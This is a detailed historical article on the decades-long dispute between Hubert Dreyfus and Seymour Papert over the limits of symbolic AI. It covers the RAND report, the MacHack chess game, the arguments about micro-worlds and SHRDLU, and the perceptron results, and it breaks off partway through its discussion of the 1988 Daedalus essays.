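# The dispute between Seymour Papert and Hubert Dreyfus over the limits of symbolic AI

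## How the quarrel began and how MIT's AI researchers treated Dreyfus

Hubert Dreyfus and Seymour Papert disagreed about how much of human intelligence a programmer could reproduce on a digital computer. Both worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) when the dispute began. Dreyfus (1929–2017) taught philosophy there and later at the University of California, Berkeley. Papert (1928–2016) was a mathematician who helped lead MIT's artificial intelligence research and later became known for Logo, a programming language for children. Dreyfus published his case against the field in 1965, Papert replied in 1968, and both were still writing about the subject twenty years later.

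Artificial intelligence was then a young field, which Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, dates to a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College. Most of its leading researchers worked on what later writers call symbolic AI, the attempt to produce intelligence with programs that apply explicit rules to symbols standing for facts. A program for stacking toy blocks, for instance, might store a symbol for "block A is on block B" and a rule that nothing can lift a block while another sits on it. When told to lift B, the program applies the rule and moves A first, using only information that a person could write down.

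Dreyfus came from phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience, and drew above all on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. A carpenter driving a nail normally attends to the job rather than to the hammer's weight or a rule for swinging it, and notices the hammer as an object with properties only when something goes wrong with it. Phenomenologists who follow Heidegger hold that this practical grasp comes before explicit facts. If that is right, it is a mistake to start with facts and rules when building an intelligent program.

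According to *The Black Knight of A.I*, a 1985 profile in Science 85, some of Dreyfus's students in the early 1960s also studied with Marvin Minsky, the founder of MIT's AI laboratory. They told Dreyfus that his philosophy of mind was out of date because AI researchers were about to solve the problems of understanding and perception. Dreyfus took this as a challenge, because if the researchers were right, his school of philosophy was wrong. In 1961 he published a half-page objection to a talk by Herbert Simon, who had written some of the first symbolic AI programs with Allen Newell. His full attack followed in 1965.

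### The 1965 report

Dreyfus gave an informal talk in August 1964 at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica, and developed it into a paper that RAND issued in December 1965. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) begins with four predictions that Simon made in 1957. Simon said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and compose music that critics took seriously, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

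Dreyfus countered these with a survey of game playing, problem solving, language translation and pattern recognition. In each field he found early, dramatic success followed by unexpected difficulty. Newell, Shaw and Simon's Logic Theorist had proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, but Newell admitted in 1962 that most of the problems in organising such programs remained unsolved. US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation and had little to show for it beyond a mechanical dictionary. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program lost its last official game, in October 1960, to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Dreyfus also reported exceptions, such as Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which had beaten a former Connecticut champion.

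His explanation was that people handle information in three ways that programs lack.

- *Fringe consciousness* is marginal awareness of what one is not attending to. A chess player can feel drawn to one part of the board without having examined the rest, whereas a program must search, guided at best by heuristics, rules of thumb that shorten a search without guaranteeing success.
- *Essence/accident discrimination* is the ability to see which features of a problem matter and which merely happen to be there. Dreyfus contrasted it with trial and error.
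- *Ambiguity tolerance* is the capacity to understand or act without first settling every possible meaning. Told to "put it over there", most people manage. The machine's alternative, as he saw it, was to enumerate the possibilities.

One of his examples shows why he thought more rules would not help. A bettor at a horse race can go by the horses' form, but a horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or its jockey may have just had a fight with the owner, and either fact could decide the race. A program that tried to check every such fact would never finish, and one with a fixed list would sometimes omit the fact that mattered. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the third edition of his book on the subject, Dreyfus (1992) described this early argument as an appeal to holism, the view that the parts of a situation get their meaning from the whole. He wrote that people's sense of what is relevant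 depends on their involvement in what they are doing, while symbols stand apart from any such activity.

From this he worked out what programmers could and could not hope to do. He divided intelligent activity into four areas, which *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) lists as associationistic, non-formal, simple formal and complex formal. Associationistic activity is the rote linking of one item to another, as when a mechanical dictionary swaps words one for one. Simple formal activity has complete rules and few enough possibilities to calculate, as in logic, tic-tac-toe and (Dreyfus thought) checkers. He considered both of these programmable. Complex formal activity, in which he included chess and go, also has exact rules but too many possibilities to work through. Non-formal activity includes most of daily life, such as following a conversation, where meaning depends on context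 and nobody can state the rules. He concluded that significant progress in the complex formal and non-formal areas would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the only known example was the brain.

Dreyfus's thesis was narrower than "machines cannot think". He accepted that the brain processes information and produces intelligence. His argument was about digital computers, which he thought were already near the limit of what they could do. According to White's *Dreyfus on the "Fringe"*, he argued that researchers could do nothing "directly" toward human-like machines and advised them to aim at a symbiosis, with computers processing discrete symbols and people doing the rest.

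In the paper, Dreyfus compared the field to alchemy, called the story of computer chess a model for studying the production of "intellectual smog", and wrote that Newell, Shaw and Simon had "kept silent" while their program was losing. He added that remaining optimistic "borders on self-delusion". Paul Armer, who had hired Dreyfus at RAND, had expected an impartial critic and held the paper back for a time. According to Pamela McCorduck's history of AI, *Machines Who Think*, Armer released it because he thought disliking a conclusion was no reason to suppress it. A note on the first page stated that the views were the author's own and that RAND reproduced such papers as a courtesy to its staff, but few readers probably paid it much attention. The quarrel became public in June 1966, when the *New Yorker* repeated the story of the ten-year-old.

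### The RAND meeting, the chess game and the memo

On 7 November 1966, RAND brought together a group of computer scientists who discussed, among other things, Dreyfus's report. The best-known account of the meeting is Dreyfus's own, in the 1972 text of his book, where he quoted from the transcript. He wrote that participants had called his report "sinister", "dishonest", "hilariously funny" and an "incredible misrepresentation of history". He did not say who had used which words, but he attributed other remarks to Papert by name. When J. C. R. Licklider, then at IBM, defended the report's recommendation that people and machines should work together, an idea Licklider had promoted independently since 1960, Papert replied, "I protest vehemently against crediting Dreyfus with any good." Papert added that it was "unprincipled" to associate oneself with even one of Dreyfus's conclusions.

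Papert gave a reason for what sounds like pure animosity. He said Dreyfus's idea of coupling people with machines rested on a thorough misunderstanding and resembled sound proposals only in its wording. Fourteen months later, he argued the same point at length, that a conclusion earns no credit if the reasoning behind it is bad. At the earlier meeting, he also defended Simon's chess prediction as a reasonable statement of what researchers considered a possible goal for the near future.

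Dreyfus complained that RAND had released only an "expurgated" transcript, and that a "tone of paranoia" still came through. The editing may have been routine. In *The Tenth RAND Computing Symposium*, the record of the next meeting in the series, Gruenberger noted that every attendee had edited and corrected the transcript before publication. If RAND followed the same practice in 1966, the speakers had a chance to soften their remarks about Dreyfus and left in the ones that were published.

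In 1967, at Papert's invitation, Dreyfus played chess against MacHack, a program written by Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT. It was much stronger than the chess programs in Dreyfus's survey. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, recalled "the pleasure of arranging" the game and of seeing Dreyfus "very roundly trounced". Dreyfus called himself "a rank amateur" and confirmed that MacHack had beaten him. The newsletter of the computing profession's special interest group on AI printed the game beside a sentence from his 1965 report saying that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". The headline was that a ten-year-old could beat the machine, but the machine could beat Dreyfus. Dreyfus protested that his sentence had been correct in 1965, and he and Papert went on arguing about what the game had shown.

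Papert's written reply, subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies", is dated January 1968. It was number 154 in the series of AI memos from Project MAC, MIT's large computing research project. The line "DRAFT — not for distribution" appears above the preface, and the table of contents lists three appendices as "to come". The lab did not hold its memos to the standard of journal articles. In *Introduction to the COMTEX Microfiche Edition of the Early MIT Artificial Intelligence Memos*, Minsky recalled that in those days "it was our strategy" to be "unscholarly", because the group assumed its work was so new that it had little need to review the literature or double-check anything. Minsky was cheerfully describing the group's research, but his attitude contrasts with Papert's memo, which mainly criticizes Dreyfus for a lack of scholarship.

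The memo's section headings show its tone. "Computers Can't Play Chess" has a subsection titled "Nor Can Dreyfus", and the chapter on the charges against Simon is titled "Liars?". Papert was candid about this tone, and introduced the chess game as a debating point that he wanted to get off his chest. In the preface, though, he gave three main reasons why he thought the reply was worth the time it took from robotics.

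Papert also wanted to defend Simon's reputation. He read the 1965 report as accusing Simon and others of boasting about successes while hiding difficulties, and he called the charges against named individuals "completely unfounded". He described Simon's papers as "models of clarity and thoughtful self-criticism" and thought that, if anything, Simon had understated in print what the field had done. Papert granted that many people had said silly things about AI. But in his experience, doubts about the honesty of AI researchers lay behind many discussions of the subject, and he wanted to address them openly. He added that Dreyfus had built much of his analysis by collecting the difficulties that Newell and Simon themselves reported and declaring them insurmountable. He had a point, since the 1965 report relies on Newell's 1962 paper about unsolved problems and even praises its "candor rare in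 the field". But Newell's candour about program organisation does not settle whether the chess team had been equally frank about its lost games, and it was the accusation about those games that had caused offence.

Papert's next reason was that Dreyfus was incompetent. He wrote that Dreyfus's facts were "almost always wrong", and that he understood programming so poorly that he classed programs a beginner could write as impossible. Worse, in Papert's view, when Dreyfus could not imagine how an algorithm might do something, he concluded that no algorithm could. The later chapters of the memo try to prove this case by case. Papert said he had made the memo long to show that the errors were not occasional.

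The reason Papert stressed most was the danger of praising a bad argument for its conclusion. He insisted that he had no quarrel with Dreyfus's beliefs about machines, which he considered banal and which "the taxi driver and my maiden Aunt Agatha" held just as firmly. He was disturbed that educated people admired Dreyfus's papers because they liked the conclusions. Friends had told him that the technical mistakes did not matter, since Dreyfus's real purpose was to convey the richness of human intelligence. Papert said he sympathised with humanists who feared what computers might do to society and to people's image of themselves. But he saw a far greater danger in giving up responsible, informed inquiry for the sake of comfort, and he called it "cowardice" to fill humanities departments with phenomenologists who promised that the computer could go no further.

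Papert's one concession to the other side's philosophers was that reading Merleau-Ponty "might even be a valuable exercise for students of robotics". He thought Merleau-Ponty had seen what was wrong with crude behaviourist models of perception, and that this insight could have given pause to some naive writers on AI. But it would bear on whether robots were feasible only if computers had to work the way those models described, and Papert denied that they did. Here he came closer to Dreyfus's position than anywhere else in the preface. Both men thought the crude models inadequate for human beings, but they disagreed about whether programs had to share the models' defects.

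### What witnesses remembered

The best-known detail of Dreyfus's treatment at MIT is that nobody from AI would eat with him. Dreyfus himself recalled that colleagues in the field "dared not be seen having lunch with me". Stager and Martinez, who admire Papert, introduce the refusals with "according to legend" in their essay *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?*. They object to online accounts that use the story to portray Dreyfus as a martyr, but accept that it is true in outline.

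Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, supported Dreyfus's account of how the AI researchers treated him, though he openly disagreed with Dreyfus's views. Daniel Crevier's history of AI quotes Weizenbaum as saying that he was the only one of the AI researchers who ate with Dreyfus in public, and that he did so deliberately to show the others that "theirs was not the way to treat a human being". He thought his colleagues' behaviour was unprofessional and childish. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* notes that his opinions on AI often put him at odds with the field's other pioneers, so he may have remembered his old colleagues harshly. But he had nothing to gain by flattering Dreyfus, and he was describing his own conduct as well as theirs.

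McCorduck, by contrast, was sympathetic to the AI researchers. She interviewed most of the leading figures for *Machines Who Think*, and in *the male gaze*, a chapter of her later memoir, she wrote of how much she had admired them, including Simon, Minsky and Papert. The hostile remarks in her history were therefore reported by someone friendly to the people who made them. In her account, Papert dismissed a third of Dreyfus's 1965 report as "gossip" and held that Dreyfus had taken every quotation out of context. Simon resented seeing "the RAND name attached to that garbage" and suspected Dreyfus of playing politics to borrow RAND's prestige. When Dreyfus objected in print to the jokes about the chess game, Simon replied that people "bitten by your sharp-toothed prose" were likely to bite back, and advised him to recover his sense of humour.

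In his letter, Simon comes close to admitting that some of the hostility was retaliation. Dreyfus had called living researchers deluded and had come close to calling some of them dishonest, and they took it personally. Dreyfus partly conceded the point in 1972, when he acknowledged the "accusatory tone" of his opening chapters but defended it as the only fitting answer to a field whose members, in his view, wrote like debaters. There is less evidence for his other explanations, which are guesses about the researchers' motives. He compared them to insecure believers, called their response a "panic-reaction", and claimed that embarrassment at his report had driven them to produce a decent chess program. Weizenbaum, whose recollection supports the claim that they shunned Dreyfus, does not mention panic.

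The quarrel seems to have been worst in the years around the report and the memo. Science 85 found that many AI researchers had since modified their position, although they still complained bitterly about Dreyfus's hectoring tone and he still ridiculed them at every opportunity. The magazine placed the turning point in the 1970s, when programs that worked well in a micro-world, a deliberately simplified domain such as a table of toy blocks, could not be extended beyond it. In 1985, Roger Schank of Yale dismissed Dreyfus as "a mystic", while Robert Wilensky, who ran the AI laboratory at Berkeley, agreed that some things resist formal rules and asked only why anyone should declare failure so early.

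Philip Agre, one of the next generation of AI researchers at MIT, took his doctorate at the AI laboratory in 1988. He had come to feel that something was wrong with the field but lacked the words for it. In his essay *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, which Jha (2004) reposted to a mailing list in *Artificial Intelligence*, Agre recalled seeking out people who claimed to be able to explain the trouble, including Dreyfus, and starting Heidegger's *Being and Time* at their prompting. He found the book impenetrable at first but persisted. Masis (2025), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, describes how Agre then tried to reform AI from within, using Heidegger's distinction between a tool in use and an object under inspection.

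## Papert's objections and Dreyfus's replies, 1968 to 1979

Papert thought that Dreyfus had conflated three claims: that digital computers have some limit, that AI research had stagnated, and that the limit lay just beyond what programs could already do. The first claim interested him little. Of course computers have limits, he wrote, since no computer can draw a round square, and neither can a person. Researchers cared whether the limit was near, and Papert thought Dreyfus's argument that it was near depended on the supposed stagnation.

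Dreyfus replied in *What Computers Can't Do*, published in January 1972, and in a long introduction he added in 1979, when he left most of the original text unchanged. He named Papert when discussing chess and micro-worlds. He argued mainly with Minsky and others about relevance, context and stagnation, so readers have to piece together his answer to Papert.

### Chess

Papert used MacHack, the chess program that beat Dreyfus in 1967, to pose a dilemma. Dreyfus had written that significant developments in games like chess would have to wait for a new kind of computer. If he counted MacHack as a significant development, Papert argued, then his method of locating the limit had failed on the example he discussed most, and there was little reason to trust it about translation or vision. If he didn't, because MacHack was merely a good tournament player, then his limit lay above the play of most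 people, and researchers who hoped for ordinary human competence were not deluded.

Papert also attacked Dreyfus's distinction between chess and checkers. Dreyfus had written that a checkers program could explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves deep. A checkers position offers about seven legal moves on average, so a program looking twenty moves ahead must examine about 7²⁰, or 80 quadrillion, sequences. At a million sequences a second, that would take some 2,500 years. Papert assumed only five moves per position and still calculated that a single game would take centuries. The number of sequences grows much faster in chess, which has about thirty moves per position, but programs for both games have to cut the search short. Papert concluded that the difference was one of degree. He added that checkers feels just as intuitive to its players as chess does, and that a simple algorithm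 had learned to play it very well.

Dreyfus answered the chess argument in 1972. MacHack had won a few tournament games, he wrote, but had since "reached a point of saturation" and lost every tournament game for two years. The computer was "at best a class C amateur", a modest club standard. He compared this with Simon's forecast that a computer would be world champion within ten years, which Papert had called reasonable. Dreyfus presented Papert's remark as a response to MacHack's success, although his own endnote dates the remark to November 1966, before the program beat Dreyfus.

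This reply works as a criticism of Simon's forecast, because the ten years were up and Simon himself had set the standard of a world champion. It supports Dreyfus's own claim much less well. He in effect answered "no" to Papert's question and added that saturation should be expected, given the limits of digital computers. But a class C player probably beats most people who know the rules, and MacHack reached that level on the kind of machine that Dreyfus had dismissed. Two bad years for one program are also poor evidence about every program that anyone might write.

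Papert drew only a narrow conclusion from the game. He considered an argument he thought Dreyfus might use, that people can look at a problem in any way they like, while a program has a fixed stock of operations. Dreyfus had that freedom at the chessboard and lost. Papert called this "merely a counter-example" to the idea that human freedom is enough to guarantee human superiority. That is a fair reading, since the game could not show that a program would one day beat masters, or that MacHack's methods would work for anything besides chess.

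### Relevance at the racetrack

Papert used the horse race from Dreyfus's 1965 report to introduce what he called the superhuman human fallacy, which is to credit people with unlimited or infallible abilities and then fault machines for lacking them. Dreyfus had argued that a program that left out possibly relevant facts would sometimes do worse than an intelligent human. Papert replied that this is true of any bettor, since someone who has not heard about the jockey's quarrel with the owner will lose money to someone who has. In Papert's view, Dreyfus had proved that machines cannot be infallible and then used the result against people who were trying to build a machine of ordinary intelligence.

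The objection is strong against the 1965 text, where Dreyfus said that people keep an "infinity of facts" on the fringes of consciousness. By 1972 he had a better account, which he directed at Minsky. Minsky had guessed that a machine would need about a hundred thousand "elements of knowledge" to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and that a million might be enough for a very great intelligence. The machine would then have to find the right element in time. Dreyfus suspected that people never face this problem, and that Minsky had created it by assuming that knowledge comes in separate facts. To recognise a chair, he wrote, is to understand its place in a life that includes furniture, tiredness and bodies of a certain shape, and none of these makes sense apart from the rest.

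Dreyfus made a similar point against John McCarthy, who led AI research at Stanford and had defined a situation as the complete state of affairs at one instant. Dreyfus used McCarthy's example of being at home. A man can be at home while he is in the backyard, and he can stand inside a house he owns but not be at home if he hasn't moved his furniture in yet. A list of physical positions would not capture the difference.

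On this view, a bettor's body, needs and familiarity with racing have already made a few facts stand out, so the bettor does not go through all the possible facts and reject most of them. Dreyfus wrote that the other possible meanings of an ambiguous word "simply do not arise" for a human being, and he thought the same was true of irrelevant facts.

This lets Dreyfus avoid the superhuman human fallacy, since his bettor no longer has to know everything and can lose like anyone else. But he also loses his proof. If people ignore nearly all the facts, a program isn't at a disadvantage merely because it does the same, provided a programmer can get it to ignore the right ones. Dreyfus thought this depended on know-how, which people have because of their bodies and interests. In 1992 he conceded that at this stage he had lacked an argument against people who believed facts and rules could represent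 such know-how.

A reviewer in The New York Review of Books had found the same gap in November 1973. Dreyfus treated the ability to tell the essential from the inessential as a special human method for solving problems. The reviewer pointed out that solving a complex problem largely consists of telling the two apart, so saying that machines cannot do this is just saying that they cannot solve the problem. People may also have a distinctive experience of a problem falling into place, but Dreyfus had not shown that a machine would need it. The reviewer added that Dreyfus seemed to want machines to be "unfailingly at least as intelligent as human beings sometimes are", which is very nearly the fallacy Papert had identified.

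### Context and simultaneous equations

Dreyfus had argued in 1965 that a computer would go round in a circle when it tried to understand a sentence. The meaning of each word depends on the context, and the context consists of the other words, so every word would have to be settled before any word could be. Papert replied with two equations:

x + y = 101

x − y = 99

Dreyfus's reasoning implies that these equations have no solution, because one needs y to find x and x to find y. But adding them eliminates y and leaves 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1. Papert noted that programmers used similar techniques every day. An assembler, the program that turns a programmer's instructions into machine code, often reaches a name before its definition, so it goes through the text once to collect the names and again to fill in what they refer to.

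Papert called Dreyfus's error the "unthinkable fallacy", which means declaring a procedure impossible because one cannot think how it would be done. Another example was Dreyfus's claim that a computer could not see the outline of a transparent cube first in one orientation and then in the other. Papert answered that one could easily do this with a program by Adolfo Guzman, which groups the regions of a line drawing into solid objects by combining clues from the corners where lines meet, each ambiguous alone. Dreyfus had also said that a machine scanning the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which the strokes at the ends of two equal lines make one look shorter, would just register the lines as equal. According to Papert, some existing programs made the same mistake as people.

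Dreyfus came closest to an answer in 1979, when he discussed David Waltz's extension of Guzman's work. Waltz's program decides whether a line in a drawing is a shadow, a crack or an edge by repeatedly discarding combinations that cannot occur together. Dreyfus compared this to solving a set of algebraic equations. He therefore accepted that a program could do the sort of thing Papert had described, though he did not mention Papert's example. He thought Waltz's program worked because the laws of geometry and optics allow only a few thousand ways for such lines to meet, and a programmer can list them all in a table. The method relies on straight lines, so it does not help with a scene full of curved objects.

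Papert had refuted the argument that Dreyfus actually gave, because mutual dependence does not stop a program from finding an answer. But he had not explained where the unknowns and the equations would come from. In his analogy, the two unknowns are already given and nothing else matters. Nobody has listed the variables in a sentence like "The box was in the pen," which the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel used to argue against fully automatic translation. A program could treat "pen" as an unknown with two possible values, a writing instrument and a child's playpen, and use the size of the box to eliminate the first. But somebody would have to tell the program that size matters here, and something else may matter in the next sentence.

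Papert had a partial reply, in which he imagined a sealed computer that sorts cubes into two stacks. An observer could describe roughly what it was doing but might never work out its exact criterion, and might then announce that "computers cannot be simulated by programs". So a program might be able to produce a behaviour even if nobody can state the rule behind it. This is a good argument against Dreyfus's broadest claim, which was about all digital computers. It is less useful to symbolic AI, whose programmers were trying to write the rules down. Papert also admitted that problems with many mutually dependent variables were hard and that mathematicians did not fully understand even the simple ones.

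### Rules about rules

Dreyfus also thought that no set of rules would be enough because people apply a rule differently in different contexts. A programmer can add a second rule to say how the first one applies, but that rule needs interpreting too, and so on without end. Dreyfus followed Ludwig Wittgenstein in holding that the regress stops in shared human practice, where people act in certain ways without a further rule to justify them. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books agreed that there must be facts of this kind about human life, but saw no reason to think them inexplicable. If scientists can explain them, perhaps programmers can model them, or at least a weaker but adequate version.

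The reviewer concluded that the arguments in Dreyfus's 1972 book left the issue open. The reviewer agreed with Dreyfus that a machine must know a great deal to follow even simple conversation, but objected that he wrote as if a machine needed a whole human world to have any intelligence at all, and so overlooked partial abilities and the intelligence of simpler animals.

Dreyfus conceded that engineers might one day build an artificial organism from analogue parts, which work with continuous quantities rather than separate digits. The reviewer also challenged this point, arguing that if engineers could build the organism to behave in chosen ways, they would understand how its structure produced its behaviour and should be able to model it on a digital computer. Dreyfus had tried to answer this objection in advance by distinguishing simulation from representation. A computer simulates a slide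 rule if it gets the same answers by any method, but represents it only if its steps correspond to comparing lengths. Some analogue devices, such as a soap film that settles into the smallest surface across a bent wire, have no separate parts for a program to represent in this way.

The reviewer admitted to not understanding this argument. The distinction matters for explaining how the brain works, but it does not help Dreyfus show that digital computers cannot behave intelligently, because a simulation that got the same results would be enough. He came close to granting this in a note to the book. He wrote that the same computer circuits could be organised to represent networks of nerve cells, and that he objected to using them for symbolic descriptions built from discrete facts, which is a much narrower claim than the one he made in 1965.

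### Stagnation and size

Papert thought Dreyfus saw stagnation because he was looking at old work. Most of the programs in the 1965 report came from a 1963 anthology of the field's earliest papers. Dreyfus also judged every project by whether it had produced intelligence, which Papert compared to judging researchers in aerodynamics by whether they could fly. Dreyfus had complained, for example, that MIT's robot took minutes to pick up a block. Papert explained that the team had chosen a slow electronic eye because it was easier to program. The team cut the time by a factor of ten while Dreyfus's paper was in press, but Papert thought even this improvement meant nothing in principle.

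He proposed that anyone assessing the prospects of robotics should separate four kinds of barrier:

- *Turing barriers* are absolute. No finite machine can get past them.
- *Theory barriers* come from what researchers do not yet know.
- *Economic barriers* come from a lack of money, programming time or computer memory.
- *People barriers* come from a shortage of talented researchers.

Papert thought economic and people barriers mattered most. He believed intelligence grows out of a large body of knowledge, so he expected any intelligent program to be very large, probably too large for one programmer to write for one IBM 7094, a big computer of the early 1960s. He complained that Dreyfus had seen small programs fail on "puny machines" and inferred a Turing barrier, without ever asking what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Papert joked that Dreyfus's theory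 of computation had no number between "twenty" and "enormous".

Dreyfus's main argument on this subject was that researchers committed what he called the first-step fallacy, the mistake of taking an early success as the first step on a continuous path to full intelligence. If the methods behind that success can't produce full intelligence, running them on a bigger computer won't help. Bruce Buchanan, reviewing the 1972 book in *Computing Reviews*, objected, as Papert had, that the research it discussed was out of date. Dreyfus replied in 1979 that some newer programs were excellent. DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemicals from laboratory measurements, could compete with human experts. But he thought it succeeded because its designers had kept it to a narrow set of facts, so its success was not evidence of progress towards general intelligence.

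Papert had the stronger logical argument. The failure of a small program does not show what a large one cannot do, and the first-step fallacy is only a warning about extrapolation, which does not establish how far symbolic AI can go. But the barriers he cited also made his own view hard to test. He could blame any disappointing result on a lack of money or people unless he said how much knowledge would be enough.

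### Micro-worlds and SHRDLU

In an internal MIT memo of 1970, Minsky and Papert asked what a program would need to know to follow a story in which a girl, Janet, tells another child, "That isn't a very good ball you have", and offers a lollipop for it. Their list included time, space, bargaining, owning, pretending, anger and the relative value of food and toys. They admitted that the list seemed endless at first, but concluded that it was "not endless" and "only large". They conjectured that new concepts would eventually become harder to find and seem less necessary. In the meantime, researchers could work on micro-worlds, each of which they described as a "fairyland" so simplified that almost any statement about it would be false of the real world.

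The outstanding example was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd finished in 1971. It simulated a robot arm that moved toy blocks and took instructions in typed English. When Winograd told it to pick up a big red block, it first moved a green one out of the way. When he told it to grasp "the pyramid" and there were three, it replied that it did not understand which one he meant. Later, after one pyramid had come up in the conversation, it took "the pyramid" to mean that one. SHRDLU could therefore use context to deal with ambiguity, though only in its world of blocks. Dreyfus called the dialogue "strikingly natural" and agreed that SHRDLU was more general than earlier language programs.

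Dreyfus named both Minsky and Papert when he objected to the idea that such programs could grow into an understanding of everyday life. He called their belief that the list would come to an end "totally unjustified" and said they had borrowed it from physics. Physicists can study a simple system in isolation and build up from there because the same laws govern all the parts. Dreyfus saw no sign that human life divides up this way. Minsky and Papert had proposed a small, self-contained theory of flattery, for instance, to help a program understand the fable of the fox and the crow. Yet they said themselves that it would be almost impossible to explain flattery to a program with no concept of purpose or intention. People do have limited worlds, such as business or the theatre, but they already understand ordinary life when they enter them. A blocks program lacks that understanding, so Dreyfus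 thought that combining it with other programs of the same kind would never supply it.

Dreyfus used ownership as a test. Winograd told SHRDLU that he owned the blue pyramid but nothing that supported a pyramid. When he asked whether he owned the box, which the pyramid was resting on, the program correctly answered no. Simon, whose forecasts Dreyfus had spent years attacking, had explained that SHRDLU only checked whether an object had the tag "owned". It could not recall how anyone had acquired the box or look for a receipt. Dreyfus went further, arguing that even a program that did those things would not understand owning unless it also understood that it could not own anything itself, because it did not belong to a community in which owning makes sense.

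Minsky and Papert could object to this last step. A programmer could add "computers cannot own things" to the list as one more fact. If everything Dreyfus found missing were a fact of that sort, the list might only need to be large.

Dreyfus's stronger evidence was the difficulty of extending SHRDLU, Winograd's program. In a 1973 grant proposal, Minsky and Papert still defended micro-worlds but reported that work on adding to SHRDLU had "not gone very far". They blamed the complicated details of the original system, an obstacle Papert could have counted as a people barrier. An MIT proposal two years later admitted more bluntly that extending such abilities to larger worlds "has not proved straightforward".

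Winograd also changed his mind. In 1971 he had expected that, to handle a wider range of conversation, he would have to expand the program's concepts in detail and perhaps reorganise some of them. He later wrote, in a passage Dreyfus quoted, that the programs of that period were "much too literal". They built up meaning from the words alone, while real speakers give only hints and rely on metaphor and unstated knowledge. This made the programs "brittle" outside a narrow, artificial kind of conversation. Winograd, who had built the best micro-world, therefore supported Dreyfus's view of micro-worlds, but he had not yet given up on symbolic AI. In 1977 he and Daniel Bobrow published a new computer language for representing knowledge, which they hoped would do better.

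## The 1988 Daedalus issue: both men on neural networks

By the mid-1980s Dreyfus had spent twenty years arguing that facts and rules would not produce intelligence, and defenders of symbolic AI kept asking him what else could. Newell and Simon counted the lack of a rival explanation as the main evidence for their own view. In *Mind Over Machine* (1986), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineering professor at Berkeley, suggested that the brain might store something like holograms of past situations and match new ones against them. Dreyfus later called this idea "somewhat vague and implausible" and admitted that nobody had found anything like a hologram in a brain.

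Neural networks gave him a better answer. A neural network consists of simple connected units. Instead of writing rules for it, a trainer supplies examples of inputs with the correct outputs, and a procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections until the network's outputs match. Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell had developed an early kind, the perceptron, in 1957, but by 1970 little research on networks remained. The research revived in the 1980s under the name connectionism, when symbolic AI seemed to have stalled and researchers were using back propagation to train networks with several layers. Dreyfus and Dreyfus reported in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* that the movement's main book, *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), sold six thousand copies on its first day.

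The revival of neural networks was awkward for Papert because many people blamed *Perceptrons* (1969), his and Minsky's mathematical study of what simple networks can and cannot do, for ending the earlier research. *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, devoted its Winter 1988 issue to AI. Papert's essay was the first of fourteen, and the Dreyfus brothers' was the second. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) recalled a planning meeting in late 1985 at which nobody had suggested that connectionism would soon dominate discussion of the field.

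### What a single-layer perceptron cannot do

The best-known limit concerns a task called "exclusive or". There are two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the correct answer is "yes" if exactly one of them is 1. A single unit multiplies the inputs x₁ and x₂ by weights w₁ and w₂, adds the results and answers "yes" if the total is above a threshold. If we write the threshold as −b, the unit answers "yes" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than zero. Training can set w₁, w₂ and b to any values. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) lists the four conditions they would have to meet:

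- Inputs 0 and 0, answer "no": b < 0
- Inputs 1 and 0, answer "yes": w₁ + b > 0
- Inputs 0 and 1, answer "yes": w₂ + b > 0
- Inputs 1 and 1, answer "no": w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

Adding the conditions for the two "yes" answers gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, which is the same as w₁ + w₂ + b > −b. Since b is negative, −b is positive, so w₁ + w₂ + b must be positive too. But the last condition requires it to be negative. No weights and threshold can satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot find any that do.

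*Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) explains the same result geometrically. If the four pairs of inputs are the corners of a square, a single unit can only divide the square with a straight line. The two "yes" corners are diagonally opposite, so no straight line can separate them from the "no" corners.

One extra unit between the inputs and the output removes the obstacle. This hidden unit has a value h, which is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. An output unit that computes x₁ + x₂ − 2h − ½ then gets a positive total in the two "yes" cases and a negative total in the others. The proof therefore does not rule out networks with more layers. The harder problem is finding suitable weights for such a network by training.

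Minsky and Papert also proved results about larger tasks. As Papert noted, a small perceptron can easily tell triangles from squares, but only a very large one can tell whether a picture shows one connected object or several. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, who led the work on *Parallel Distributed Processing*, called the analysis "exactly correct" for single-layer machines but disagreed with what readers had concluded about other networks. Minsky and Papert had encouraged that conclusion by reporting their "intuitive judgment" that extending perceptrons to more layers was "sterile", although they also called testing this judgment an important research problem.

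*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, describes the dominant view that *Perceptrons* curbed enthusiasm for perceptrons and their multilayer extensions. It also reports Minsky and Papert's reply, in a 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, that research had already slowed by 1969 for lack of new results. But according to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, the two began circulating drafts in about 1965, so the drafts could have contributed to a slowdown before the book was published.

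### The Dreyfus brothers' essay

The brothers began with two rival visions of the computer from the 1950s. Newell and Simon saw it as a machine for manipulating symbols by formal rules. They proposed that such a machine, which they called a "physical symbol system", "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They meant that anything intelligent will turn out to be such a system, and that any such system of sufficient size can be organised to be intelligent. Rosenblatt saw the computer as a way to model the brain. He thought it would be easier to describe a physical system and study what it learned than to specify intelligent behaviour first and then design a machine to produce it.

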